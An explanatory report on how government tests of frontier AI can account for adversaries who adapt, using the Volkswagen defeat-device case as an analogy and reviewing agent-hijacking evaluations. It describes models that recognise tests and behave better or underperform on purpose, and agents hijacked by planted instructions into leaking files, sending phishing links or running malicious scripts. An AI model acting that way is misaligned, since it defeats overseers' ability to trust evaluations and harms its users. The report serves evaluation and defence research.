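# How government evaluations of frontier AI models can account for adversaries who adapt

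## Who adapts to a test, and how a test can take it into account

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Several governments test these models, before or after release, for abilities and weaknesses that could endanger the public. Testers give the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and count how many it completes. They also have specialists try to misuse it, and they measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model's help than without it.

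CAISI is part of the US standards agency NIST. It makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out this mandate, using the name the centre took in autumn 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that has been building its own team of testers since November 2023. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

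An evaluation may test what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold, or whether it behaves safely when it acts on its own. To learn what a model can do, testers use elicitation, which means trying to draw out its full ability with better prompts, software tools, further training or more computation. Safeguards are measures meant to stop the model from giving harmful help, such as refusal training or a filter on its replies, and testers try to defeat them as an attacker would. Behaviour matters most when the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. Testers then check whether it follows its instructions, and whether text that a stranger put on a web page can make it act against its user's interests.

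A model that refuses a question about pathogens scores the same as one that doesn't know the answer, so UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) lists breaking safeguards among the methods for measuring capability. It also describes a tiered procedure that starts with a week or two of automated tests. A worrying result leads to manual work, including new attack strategies, and then to weeks of probing by experts. The institute thought the science was too young to certify any system as safe, and it left open how often a light test misses something that a heavier one would catch.

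That gap matters a good deal once somebody adapts. An automated test is usually fixed, meaning that the tester chooses its tasks or attacks in advance and does not change them in response to the system. If adaptation gets a model through the fixed test, the human attackers may never test it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), CAISI's draft guidance on automated tests, acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every evaluation objective. On 24 November 2026 the centre released another draft for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence.

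### Four parties who may adapt

A misuser wants harmful help from a model and has to get past its safeguards. The misuser acts after the developer has chosen its defences, and can try again after every reply. Those replies are usually all the misuser sees, but according to *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), an attacker who revises each attempt can use them to "learn where the defense holds and where it gives way". Misusers range from one person with a free evening to a criminal group with money, accounts and hired skill.

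Someone who alters or copies the model may see far more. Anyone can download, run and alter the numerical parameters of an open-weight model, so this actor can inspect every internal value, strip out the refusal training and teach the model new skills. A thief who steals a closed model's parameters can do the same. A rival without the parameters can still use distillation, which means training another model on the outputs of a stronger one. Most of this happens after the test, in private and with no deadline, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The resources of such actors vary enormously. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, RAND, 2024) sorts attackers by operational capacity, and its top class covers operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

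The developer adapts before the test begins. It knows the public benchmarks and its own earlier results, may receive the tester's comments, and can spend part of a very large training budget on raising its score. It can do this without intending to deceive anyone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites Goodhart's law, which holds that once a metric becomes a compliance target, people optimise for the metric instead of the outcome it is meant to measure. A developer does this when it trains on questions resembling the published ones. A carmaker went further by using software that recognised the emissions test.

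The model itself can also adapt while the test runs. It can draw on the wording of the task, the files and tools the tester supplies, and whatever its training taught it about tests, and it can use as much text and computation as the tester allows. If it can tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness, it may behave better in the test than in use, or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task. Training that rewards good conduct in test-like settings could produce the same gap without any scheming by the model. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that developers can train against a published method for detecting evaluation awareness, and the model may then stop mentioning the test while still acting differently in it. The paper recommends rotating the methods and holding some probes back, which it considers a partial remedy.

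A tester can try to keep the test unpredictable for the developer and make it look like ordinary use to the model. Neither precaution helps much against adversaries who act after testing ends. The tester has to use the test to predict what they will achieve, and that prediction depends on who they are.

### What a test should estimate

A threat model describes who the adversary is, what it wants, knows and can access, and what resources it has. Those resources, called the attack budget, are time, money, skill, computation and number of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version for jailbreaks, which are attacks that bypass a model's safeguards. This version has a criterion for success, a probability distribution over harmful goals, and the resources and information available to the attacker.

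*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests defences against an attacker who may change a pop-up and the look of web pages it controls, but not the user's task, the agent's parameters or prompt, or the defence. The attacker can query the defended agent for up to 10 rounds and read its responses. A weaker variant cannot query the defended agent and reuses pages that worked on a different one. Ten rounds is a small number, and a defence that withstands them could still fail if the attacker had 100.

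Given a threat model, the quantity to estimate is the worst result that any attack within the budget can achieve. Write B for the budget and p(a) for the probability that attack a reaches its goal. The target is then

W(B) = the largest p(a) among all attacks a that cost no more than B.

An "attack" here is a whole plan, including the rule the attacker uses to revise each attempt after seeing the last reply. A test built on a fixed list of n attacks usually reports the average of p(a) over the list rather than W(B). If every attack on the list fits the budget, that average cannot exceed W(B), and it can be far lower. Suppose that 99 attacks on a list of 100 always fail and the remaining one works 90% of the time. The average is 0.9%, but a misuser who finds the one good attack, or reads about it online, succeeds 90% of the time.

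The list may also lack a good attack, because its compilers wrote it before the defence existed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original evaluations had reported success rates near zero for most of the 12.

People disagree about how large B should be. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plentiful computation because they want to know whether a defence works at all, and they think little of one that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary processors. A government also has reason to care how much effort an attack takes. Most would-be misusers will never mount an attack that takes specialists several weeks, so UK AISI wants test prompts to mimic a novice's where the feared harm comes from novices. Estimating W at several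 budgets seems better than arguing over a single one, because the same safeguard may stop a hobbyist but fail against a state.

### Repeated tries

The number of tries is the easiest part of a budget to put into figures. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then K tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. At least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If an attack works 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success is about 64% in 50 tries (1 − 0.98^50) and about 98% in 200 tries. Two testers could therefore correctly report 2% and 98% for the same attack on the same model, if one reports the success rate per try and the other reports the chance of at least one success in 200 tries.

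Researchers do compare such figures as if they were alike. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreaking method and 31% for an older one. The study used one response per request for the older method, but picked the most promising of 392 for the newer one. Even if each response had only a 1% chance of success, 392 responses would give a 98% chance of at least one success. The same team then sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat model, 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies more random. Of these requests, 83% succeeded at least once. In CAISI's agent-hijacking tests, the success rate also rose when attacks were repeated.

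Repeated attempts also give the grader, the program that scores replies, more chances to make mistakes. If it wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as successes, then 200 harmless replies will produce at least one false success about 87% of the time. Somebody therefore has to read the replies marked as successes, as Nasr and colleagues did.

The formula assumes that tries are independent, but in real attacks they can be dependent. A misuser who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts, while one whose account the developer closes after the tenth try does worse. The formula can also mislead when applied to an average success rate, because success rates differ between harmful requests. If one request in fifty always succeeds and the others never do, the average is 2% after one try and still 2% after 200.

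Reality lies between these extremes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of success rates with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of tries N, the share of requests on which at least one try succeeds is then approximately

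1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. A small α means that many requests almost never succeed, so the share grows slowly. With α = 0.4 and β = 19.6 the average for one try is again 2%, but the exact calculation gives about 40% after 50 tries and 62% after 200, well short of the 64% and 98% above.

Attacks differ in how fast they improve with repetition, so ranking them by a single try can mislead. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Using only 100 tries per request, their method predicted success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

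The same problem arises when the tries come from many users. If n requests have success probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Evaluation sets hold hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models answer billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the ten riskiest requests in a small sample to forecast the risk of the riskiest requests in a much larger one. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Their simulated misusers did not adapt, so the forecasts cover more attacks of a similar kind but not new kinds.

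### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Even a test with adaptive attackers may miss the best attack, so the best one found gives only a lower bound on W(B). Tests of capability have the same limit. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may have lacked only a better prompt, a tool or more time. Tests therefore give lower bounds on capability and cannot by themselves give upper bounds.

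*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a common class of memory errors in software. Other researchers then built better supporting software around the same model, and the figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

More computation can have a similar effect. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimated the length of the longest cyber tasks, measured by the time a skilled human needs, on which frontier models succeed 80% of the time. The estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) to 14 hours with 50 million. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the institute treats it as a lower bound. If the score has stopped rising,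 the result is harder to interpret. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that extra computation may have stopped helping, or that the rules of the test may have kept the model from using it well. Tests can also be too easy to show the limit of a model's ability. UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite.

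The lower bound holds only if the success was genuine. A score can overstate ability if testers tune their methods on the same tasks that count toward it, or if an agent finds the answers instead of working them out.

For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing can in principle put an upper bound on what attackers could get a model to do. If testers are better than any attacker at drawing out a dangerous ability, their failure is evidence that attackers will fail too. Testers can have advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training and permission to train it further. They lose those advantages if the model's parameters are open or stolen, and it is hard to know whether they can match a state whose skills are secret. A companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), adds that the argument must also assume that the testers have thought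 of every route to harm, that the test tasks are a fair stand-in for the real ones, and that elicitation was adequate. A test score does not establish any of these assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify assuming full elicitation for a model that might underperform on purpose.

A government can still make a narrower claim, that a team with stated skills and access did or did not succeed within a stated number of hours. It needs to renew that claim as attackers' methods and resources change. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) asks developers to name the threat actors they have in mind and to reassess their safeguards regularly, because new jailbreaks appear. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body, asks for regular updates to the threat models. As the cost per token falls, many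 more people can also afford an amount of computation that only a well-funded group could afford at the time of the test.

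## Car emissions tests: a firm that recognised the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the US government's laboratory emissions test. The cars passed the test for years while emitting far more nitrogen oxides (NOx) on the road. These gases help form ozone and can make asthma worse. Researchers later recovered enough of the software to show how it worked, so this case of a regulated firm adapting to a government test is unusually well documented.

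Under the US Clean Air Act, a manufacturer must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that its cars meet the emission limits, and it may sell only cars covered by an EPA certificate. The EPA cannot certify a car with a defeat device, which is any part or program that weakens the emission controls in normal driving, with a few exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage.

### Why software could recognise the test

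In the laboratory, the car's wheels turn on rollers while the car stays in place, and a driver follows a speed prescribed for each moment. The main US cycle, called FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Regulators publish the speed profile so that an independent laboratory can repeat the test fairly. Contag, Li and colleagues point out in *How They Did It* that publishing the profile also lets a manufacturer prepare for the test. Anyone with the profile can work out how far the car will have travelled at every second.

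When the engine started, Volkswagen's software checked that temperatures and air pressure were within a broad range. It then compared the time and distance driven with pairs of curves, each pair drawn around a known test cycle. The engine ran in its clean mode as long as the drive stayed between at least one pair. Once the drive had strayed outside them all, the software switched to the settings for ordinary driving. Because the software assumed a test until something ruled one out, its mistakes made cars run clean for a few miles on the road but never made them fail a test.

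Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that the supplier Bosch had written the code and that Volkswagen had enabled it. The device also grew, from five pairs of curves in documents from 2007 to seven in documents from 2009 and ten in later software. Some software for the Passat, dated December 2014, checked the steering wheel as well. For the three loosest profiles, if the wheel turned more than 20 degrees from straight ahead, the software concluded that the car wasn't being tested, since nobody has to steer on rollers. California's regulator had already begun to investigate Volkswagen's emissions by then, and the firm was still refining its detector. It isn't clear from the code why the engineers added the steering check.

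Volkswagen had something to gain from recognising the test, because feeding exhaust gas back into the engine lowers NOx but produces more soot, which wears out the particle filter. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would have lasted 50,000 miles at normal load, when the rules required 120,000.

Cruder ways of detecting a test can also work. Between 1991 and 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs that used a running air conditioner to detect that no test was under way, because laboratories at the time tested with it off. The Fiat 500X used a timer, which works because emissions tests are short. A car can keep its emissions low for about as long as a test lasts and then change its settings.

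### Measurements on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation, awarded West Virginia University about $69,000 to measure emissions from three diesel cars in normal driving, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). Thompson, Carder and colleagues (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014) fitted each car with portable instruments and drove it over five Californian routes covering highways, city streets and hills. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for NOx, and another 5 to 20 times. Both were Volkswagens, as the university later confirmed in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015).

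The same two cars passed when California's own laboratory tested them on rollers. They emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of NOx per kilometre over the official cycle, against a limit of about 0.043. Cold starts raise NOx, but they cannot explain the higher emissions on the road, because the laboratory cycle included a cold start and the road tests began with the engine warm. The cars' diagnostic systems reported no fault.

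Still, a high reading on the road does not prove cheating. The third car met the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times the limit in the hills, and one of the Volkswagens met it when cruising on flat highway. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars. They found a discrepancy large enough for regulators to demand an explanation. They found it because the test was ordered by a body that the carmaker neither chose nor paid, and this kind of independence also matters for auditors' incentives.

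In September 2015, after the EPA and California pressed it, Volkswagen admitted using defeat devices. The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the notice alleged that software in roughly 482,000 diesel cars sold in the United States since 2008 turned the full emission controls on only during official tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the NOx standard.

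The count later rose to about 590,000 because Volkswagen's larger 3.0-litre diesels also had a device. They emitted up to nine times the standard. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company agreed in January 2017 to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, and another $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

### How the tests changed

A week after the first notice, the EPA wrote to all manufacturers, warning them to expect extra tests in any conditions that a driver might reasonably meet in normal use (Bunker 2015, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*). The letter specified no driving cycle, so manufacturers had no new profile to program into their cars. It does not mention roads, but Daly and Krisher (2015) of the Associated Press reported that the EPA was adding on-road tests. The agency cited an existing regulation that let it choose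 its own cycles when looking for a defeat device, so it did not need a new law.

The new tests produced a result within six weeks. According to the EPA's November release, reprinted by ScienceBlog, the agency ran them on every 2015 and 2016 light diesel model on sale in the country, and they led directly to the notice about the 3.0-litre engines. This is good evidence that unannounced conditions can expose a device built for the old test, but weaker evidence about devices a firm might design once it expects such tests.

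Since September 2017 the European Union has instead required new models to pass a road test with portable instruments as well as a laboratory test. According to DieselNet's technical guide, *EU*, the road limit is the laboratory limit multiplied by a "conformity factor", which allows for the fact that portable equipment is less exact. For a diesel car the laboratory limit is 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. The first factor was 2.1, which allowed 168 milligrams on the road. Later rules cut it to 1.43 and then to 1.1, which allows 88 milligrams.

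The rules for these road tests are public. They define which trips count by setting bounds on conditions such as altitude gain and how hard the driver accelerates, and Empa, a Swiss research institute, notes that they allow outside temperatures down to −7 degrees Celsius. A manufacturer could in principle program a car to detect when a trip falls outside the bounds. But the bounds cover so much ordinary driving that a car that runs clean whenever a trip might count will run clean most of the time. Knowing the test conditions is therefore much less useful to a firm in Europe than in the American tests, which rely on the firm not knowing them.

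Europe also tests cars after they are sold. Approval authorities must check them every year, and the European Commission's *Clean Mobility* explains that independent parties can run officially recognised tests through accredited laboratories. These checks cover a car for its first five years or 100,000 kilometres. The next set of rules, Euro 7, also covers on-board monitoring systems, according to the text on EU Monitor.

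### Whether real emissions fell

Laboratory limits alone had done little to reduce diesel NOx emissions on the road. ICCT's *Determination of Real-World Emissions from Passenger Vehicles Using Remote Sensing Data* (2018) used data from roadside sensors that measure the exhaust of passing cars, and found almost no reduction in diesel NOx between the Euro 2 and Euro 5 standards. Most of the gap between the limits and emissions on the road did not come from hidden software like Volkswagen's. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard, according to a University of Michigan article. Many of the makers did not hide the devices responsible, and claimed that the law's exemptions covered them.

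Emissions fell sharply once the road test became compulsory. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's own laboratory, has tested 117 cars on the road since 2015, about a quarter of them models approved before road testing began. Its *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) reports that most of the older diesels exceeded their laboratory limits of 180 or 80 milligrams per kilometre, and some emitted several grams. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules met the new road limits. The sample is small and the laboratory belongs to the body that wrote the rules, but neither easily explains a fall from grams to well under 200 milligrams.

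The test's own contribution to the fall is harder to estimate, since the scandal and the fines came in the same years. Carbon dioxide offers a rough comparison, because the EU road test limits NOx and particles, while carbon dioxide is still tested in the laboratory. European auditors found no meaningful cut in conventional cars' real-world carbon dioxide emissions over a decade, as reported in Fuels & Lubes' *Europe falling short on curbing car emissions, auditors warn*. That fits the view that firms improve what somebody measures on the road, though heavier cars might also explain it.

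Repairs to cars already sold reduced emissions less than new designs did. *Post-Dieselgate* (Grange, Farren and colleagues, 2020) found from roadside measurements that repaired Volkswagens emitted 36% less NOx with the 1.6-litre engine and 30% less with the 2.0-litre one.

Some of the old problem remains at the limits of the test conditions. The Joint Research Centre's *European Market Surveillance of Pollutant Emissions from Internal Combustion Engine Vehicles* (2024) reports no failures in the standard laboratory and road tests of 2023. However, one diesel emitted relatively high levels of NOx at high altitude, where its software switched off exhaust gas recirculation. National authorities had in principle approved this as an "auxiliary emissions strategy", the legal name for a setting that departs from the normal one for a declared reason. A 2023 European Union regulation provides for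 an indicator in new cars that shows testers when such a strategy is active.

### The inspection game

Game theorists study this kind of contest as an inspection game, in which one party decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check. Suppose that a violation is worth g to the firm. The regulator inspects with probability q, and an inspection detects a violation with probability d, so the regulator catches a cheating firm with probability qd. The firm then forfeits its gain and also loses P in fines and reputation. On average, violating is worth

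(1 − qd) × g − qd × P = g − qd(g + P).

Complying is worth zero on the same scale. The firm therefore does at least as well by complying when g − qd(g + P) is zero or less, which means

q ≥ g / (d(g + P)).

If g = 10, P = 90 and d = 0.5, the regulator has to inspect with a probability q of at least 10 / (0.5 × 100) = 0.2, or one firm in five. If the firm learns to recognise the test and d falls to 0.05, the required q rises to 10 / (0.05 × 100) = 2, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Even if the regulator inspects it every time, the firm still gains 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5 on average by cheating.

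The regulator could raise the penalty instead. P has to rise from 90 to 190 if the regulator inspects every firm, and to 990 if it still inspects only one in five. Contag and colleagues observe that regulators rely on heavy fines because testing from the outside rarely exposes a software device. Volkswagen's $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties comes to about $7,300 a car, not counting the separate settlements over the cars. If its managers foresaw a penalty of about that size, they presumably thought they were very unlikely to be caught.

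Repeating a weak inspection helps only if the inspections differ in ways the firm cannot foresee, such as the route, the weather or the date. If each inspection had an independent 5% chance of detecting the cheating, 14 of them would catch the firm with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. But repeated runs of a published cycle are far from independent. Software that recognises the cycle on the first run will recognise it on the fourteenth, so the regulator learns no more from 14 tests than from one. Unannounced conditions directly raise the chance of detection, d, and a few tests under such conditions may deter more cheating than any number of standard tests.

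The calculation treats q as fixed. In the full game, the regulator chooses q and has to pay for inspections. If every firm complied, the regulator would be tempted to save money by inspecting less, and cheating would become profitable again. In the usual solution, both sides act partly at random and some violations remain. A recognisable test is worse, because no choice of q can then make complying more profitable than cheating.

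A fixed test cycle lets a regulator compare two cars fairly and gives a firm a clear standard to design for. Road tests are less predictable and partly lose these advantages, which is why the EU began with a loose conformity factor of 2.1.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate records how a car behaved during the test. The regulator can apply that result to later driving only by assuming that the car behaves the same way when nobody is measuring it, and a defeat device makes that assumption false. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that a finite test cannot bound what an adaptive adversary does after observation ends. A stricter laboratory test before the sale would not have helped against Volkswagen, whose software would have run the engine clean for as long as it recognised the test. Checks on cars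 in use help because the firm no longer knows of a date after which cheating is safe, at least until the car is too old for the checks to cover.

A government that tests an AI model before release is in much the same position as the EPA before 2015, but the EPA had the great advantage that NOx has an agreed physical measure. The West Virginia team could compare grams per kilometre on the road with grams per kilometre on the rollers, without a theory of what Volkswagen was doing. Many of the harms that governments fear from AI have no such unit. Whether a model's answer about a pathogen would help somebody build a weapon depends on what the reader already knows and does next, and experts may disagree about it. Any harm may come months later, with nothing to connect it to the model. The comparison with cars holds better where success is easy to judge, as when an agent either breaks into a practice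 network or doesn't.

The car investigators could also inspect the software. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searched each version for the curves used to recognise the test. It took less than two minutes per version on average and flagged more than 400 of about 900 versions. A neural network has no labelled list of tests to search for. Some models recognise tests though nobody intended them to, and the inspection game fits that case poorly because it assumes that a firm weighs g against P before deciding to cheat. A fine can give a developer a reason to look for such behaviour only if the developer has a test that the model does not recognise.

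## Agent hijacking tests: attackers who revise their attacks

An AI agent that handles email, web pages or files for its user also reads whatever strangers have put in them. In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in that material to divert the agent from its user's task. Someone who asks an agent to summarise the morning's messages may get a good summary and never learn that the agent also sent a private file to one of the senders. Agents are vulnerable because the model usually receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's text as a single input, and cannot reliably tell which parts to follow.

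A tester can easily check whether the agent sent the file, but choosing the attack is harder. Once a developer releases a model, attackers have something fixed to study, as Volkswagen's engineers did with a driving cycle that stayed the same for years. Attackers can then rewrite the planted text until the model follows it. To predict how well an agent will resist attacks, the tester has to do some of that rewriting first.

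### The US test of January 2025

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an early government attempt at such a test. The centre used AgentDojo, a free test environment from researchers at ETH Zurich that imitates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging app Slack. In each scenario, the agent uses simulated tools to do a legitimate task and comes across data containing an attack. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

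CAISI tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024 and which resisted AgentDojo's attacks better than most models. Its staff spent several days fixing faults in AgentDojo's environment and adding tasks with more serious harms. In these tasks, the attacker tried to make the agent run a program from an untrusted address, send out the user's data in bulk, or email a phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently complied with each kind of attack.

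CAISI and UK AISI then assembled a red team, a group that attacks a system to test it, and wrote new attacks for this particular model. The team developed the attacks on a random subset of the workspace tasks and measured success on the rest, so the results don't come from tuning the attacks to the tasks used for measurement. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

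The upgraded Sonnet resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor had, so a tester with only those attacks would have found the results reassuring. The comparison does not show how much of the rise in attack success came from tailoring the new attacks to the model and how much came from the red team's skill, since a good red team might have written attacks that beat the old ones on any model.

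CAISI also analyzed five of the attacker's tasks separately, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files and then demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but some tasks succeeded far more often than others. Running a malicious script was both likely to succeed and dangerous. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

That is a small rise for 25 tries. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each independent try, two tries would bring the success rate to 82%, and 25 would bring it to practically 100%. The chance of success must therefore have varied a good deal between attacks. Suppose a fifth of the attacks never succeed and each of the others succeeds 71% of the time. The average success rate is then 57% after one try and 80% after 25, and more tries would not raise it.

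In later tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, repeated attacks also succeeded less often than they would have if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would have been about 38% for ten and 99% for 100.

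CAISI tried the same attack 25 times. An attacker who revises the attack after each failure might succeed where repetition never would.

### Learning from earlier replies

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much attackers gain by revising their attacks. One language model attacked another in 21 invented tasks, such as reviewing an expense claim or assessing a supplier. After each round, the attacker saw its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and feedback from the scoring program. The defender started every round with no memory of earlier ones, as an agent would if the attacker opened a new session. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles. Each of the nine pairings had five contests per task, for a total of 945. A contest ended at the first successful attack or after 15 rounds.

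| Rounds allowed | Attacks on Opus 4.6 | Attacks on GPT-5.4 | Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one round would have recorded three successful attacks in 945 contests. By round 15 there were 108, and the number was still rising.

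An attacker with 15 tries also has 15 chances to get lucky, so the table alone doesn't show that learning matters. In a smaller experiment, Jain and colleagues gave all attackers 15 tries but hid the earlier attempts and replies from half of them. Attackers who could see the history won 13 of 36 contests, and those who couldn't won none of 36. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had repaired. The experiment also covered only three tasks, and a true win rate of nearly 10% could still produce no wins in 36 contests. Still, chance is a poor explanation for the remaining 11 wins against none. This is better evidence for adaptation than CAISI's comparison because both groups had the same attacking models and the same number of tries.

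Memory also helps the defender. In another experiment, attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 contests when the defender had no memory of earlier rounds, and in 17 of 54 when it kept that memory. A tester who lets the agent keep its memory may therefore report a much lower success rate than an attacker could achieve by starting new sessions.

The absolute rates are less reliable than the differences between them. A broader scoring rule, which also counts forbidden text that appears inside a refusal, raises the number of successes from 108 to 152. The defenders had no real tools, and the attacking models may have refused to try some strategies that a person would use.

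### Programs and people as attackers

Nasr and colleagues used both programs and people to re-test 12 published defences in October 2025. Some add warnings to the model's instructions or train it to ignore planted commands. Others filter suspicious text or run a check that is meant to be hidden from the attacker.

For eight of the defences, the team ran an automated search in AgentDojo. One language model proposed attacks, another scored the results, and the program revised the most promising attempts, using up to 800 queries per scenario. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against a model specially trained to resist hijacking, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. Against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, the fixed attack never succeeded, while the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. The median successful search took between 13 and 110 queries, depending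 on the model and defence.

The people took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both they and the program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69%. The comparison favored the contestants, because together they had many independent starts and the program had one. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. A single run of the program was thus about as good as a dedicated contestant, but a government that relied on it would have missed nearly a third of the weaknesses that the contestants found as a group.

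Developers have since added automated attackers, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, to their own testing. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of the direct attacks that GPT-Red generated, but against 3.77% of attacks hidden in outside content. If a developer trains its models against its own attacker, a low failure rate may show only that the model has learned to resist that attacker.

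Developers who test their own defences against adaptive attacks can still miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. Those defences protected a different kind of system, which attackers fool with slightly altered inputs such as images. A developer whose attack fails has every reason to stop and publish, so it is worth paying a second team that has a reason to break the defence.

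The re-test doesn't show that every defence fails. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan the agent's actions before it reads any outside text, because the attacks could not have worked against them in most of the chosen scenarios. Such systems suit fewer tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do. Where they suit the task, they may protect a user better than any amount of training to resist planted commands.

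### The contest published in March 2026

Gray Swan also ran a much larger contest, with UK AISI among the sponsors. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks. They made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use software tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In 32 of them, an attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply. A program checked the action and a language model graded the reply.

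Contestants knew more than most real attackers would. They could read the conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew which action they had to make the agent take. They watched how the agent responded, revised their text as often as they liked, and submitted it for judging when they thought it had worked. The organisers gave the models random false names so that contestants would not all target a famous one.

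The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants hijacked Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted (35%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The share of scenarios is more useful to a government than the rate per attempt, because an attacker with one particular goal needs only one text that works. Successes also kept growing roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the contestants were running out of ideas.

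The success rate per attempt depends heavily on who is attacking. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and failed experiments by all contestants lowered the average. Such averages can be misleading. In the smaller contest by Nasr and colleagues, submissions against five of six models succeeded more often with a filter called PromptGuard than without it. A filter that blocks suspicious text is very unlikely to help an attacker, so the difference presumably came from who took part and how they attacked.

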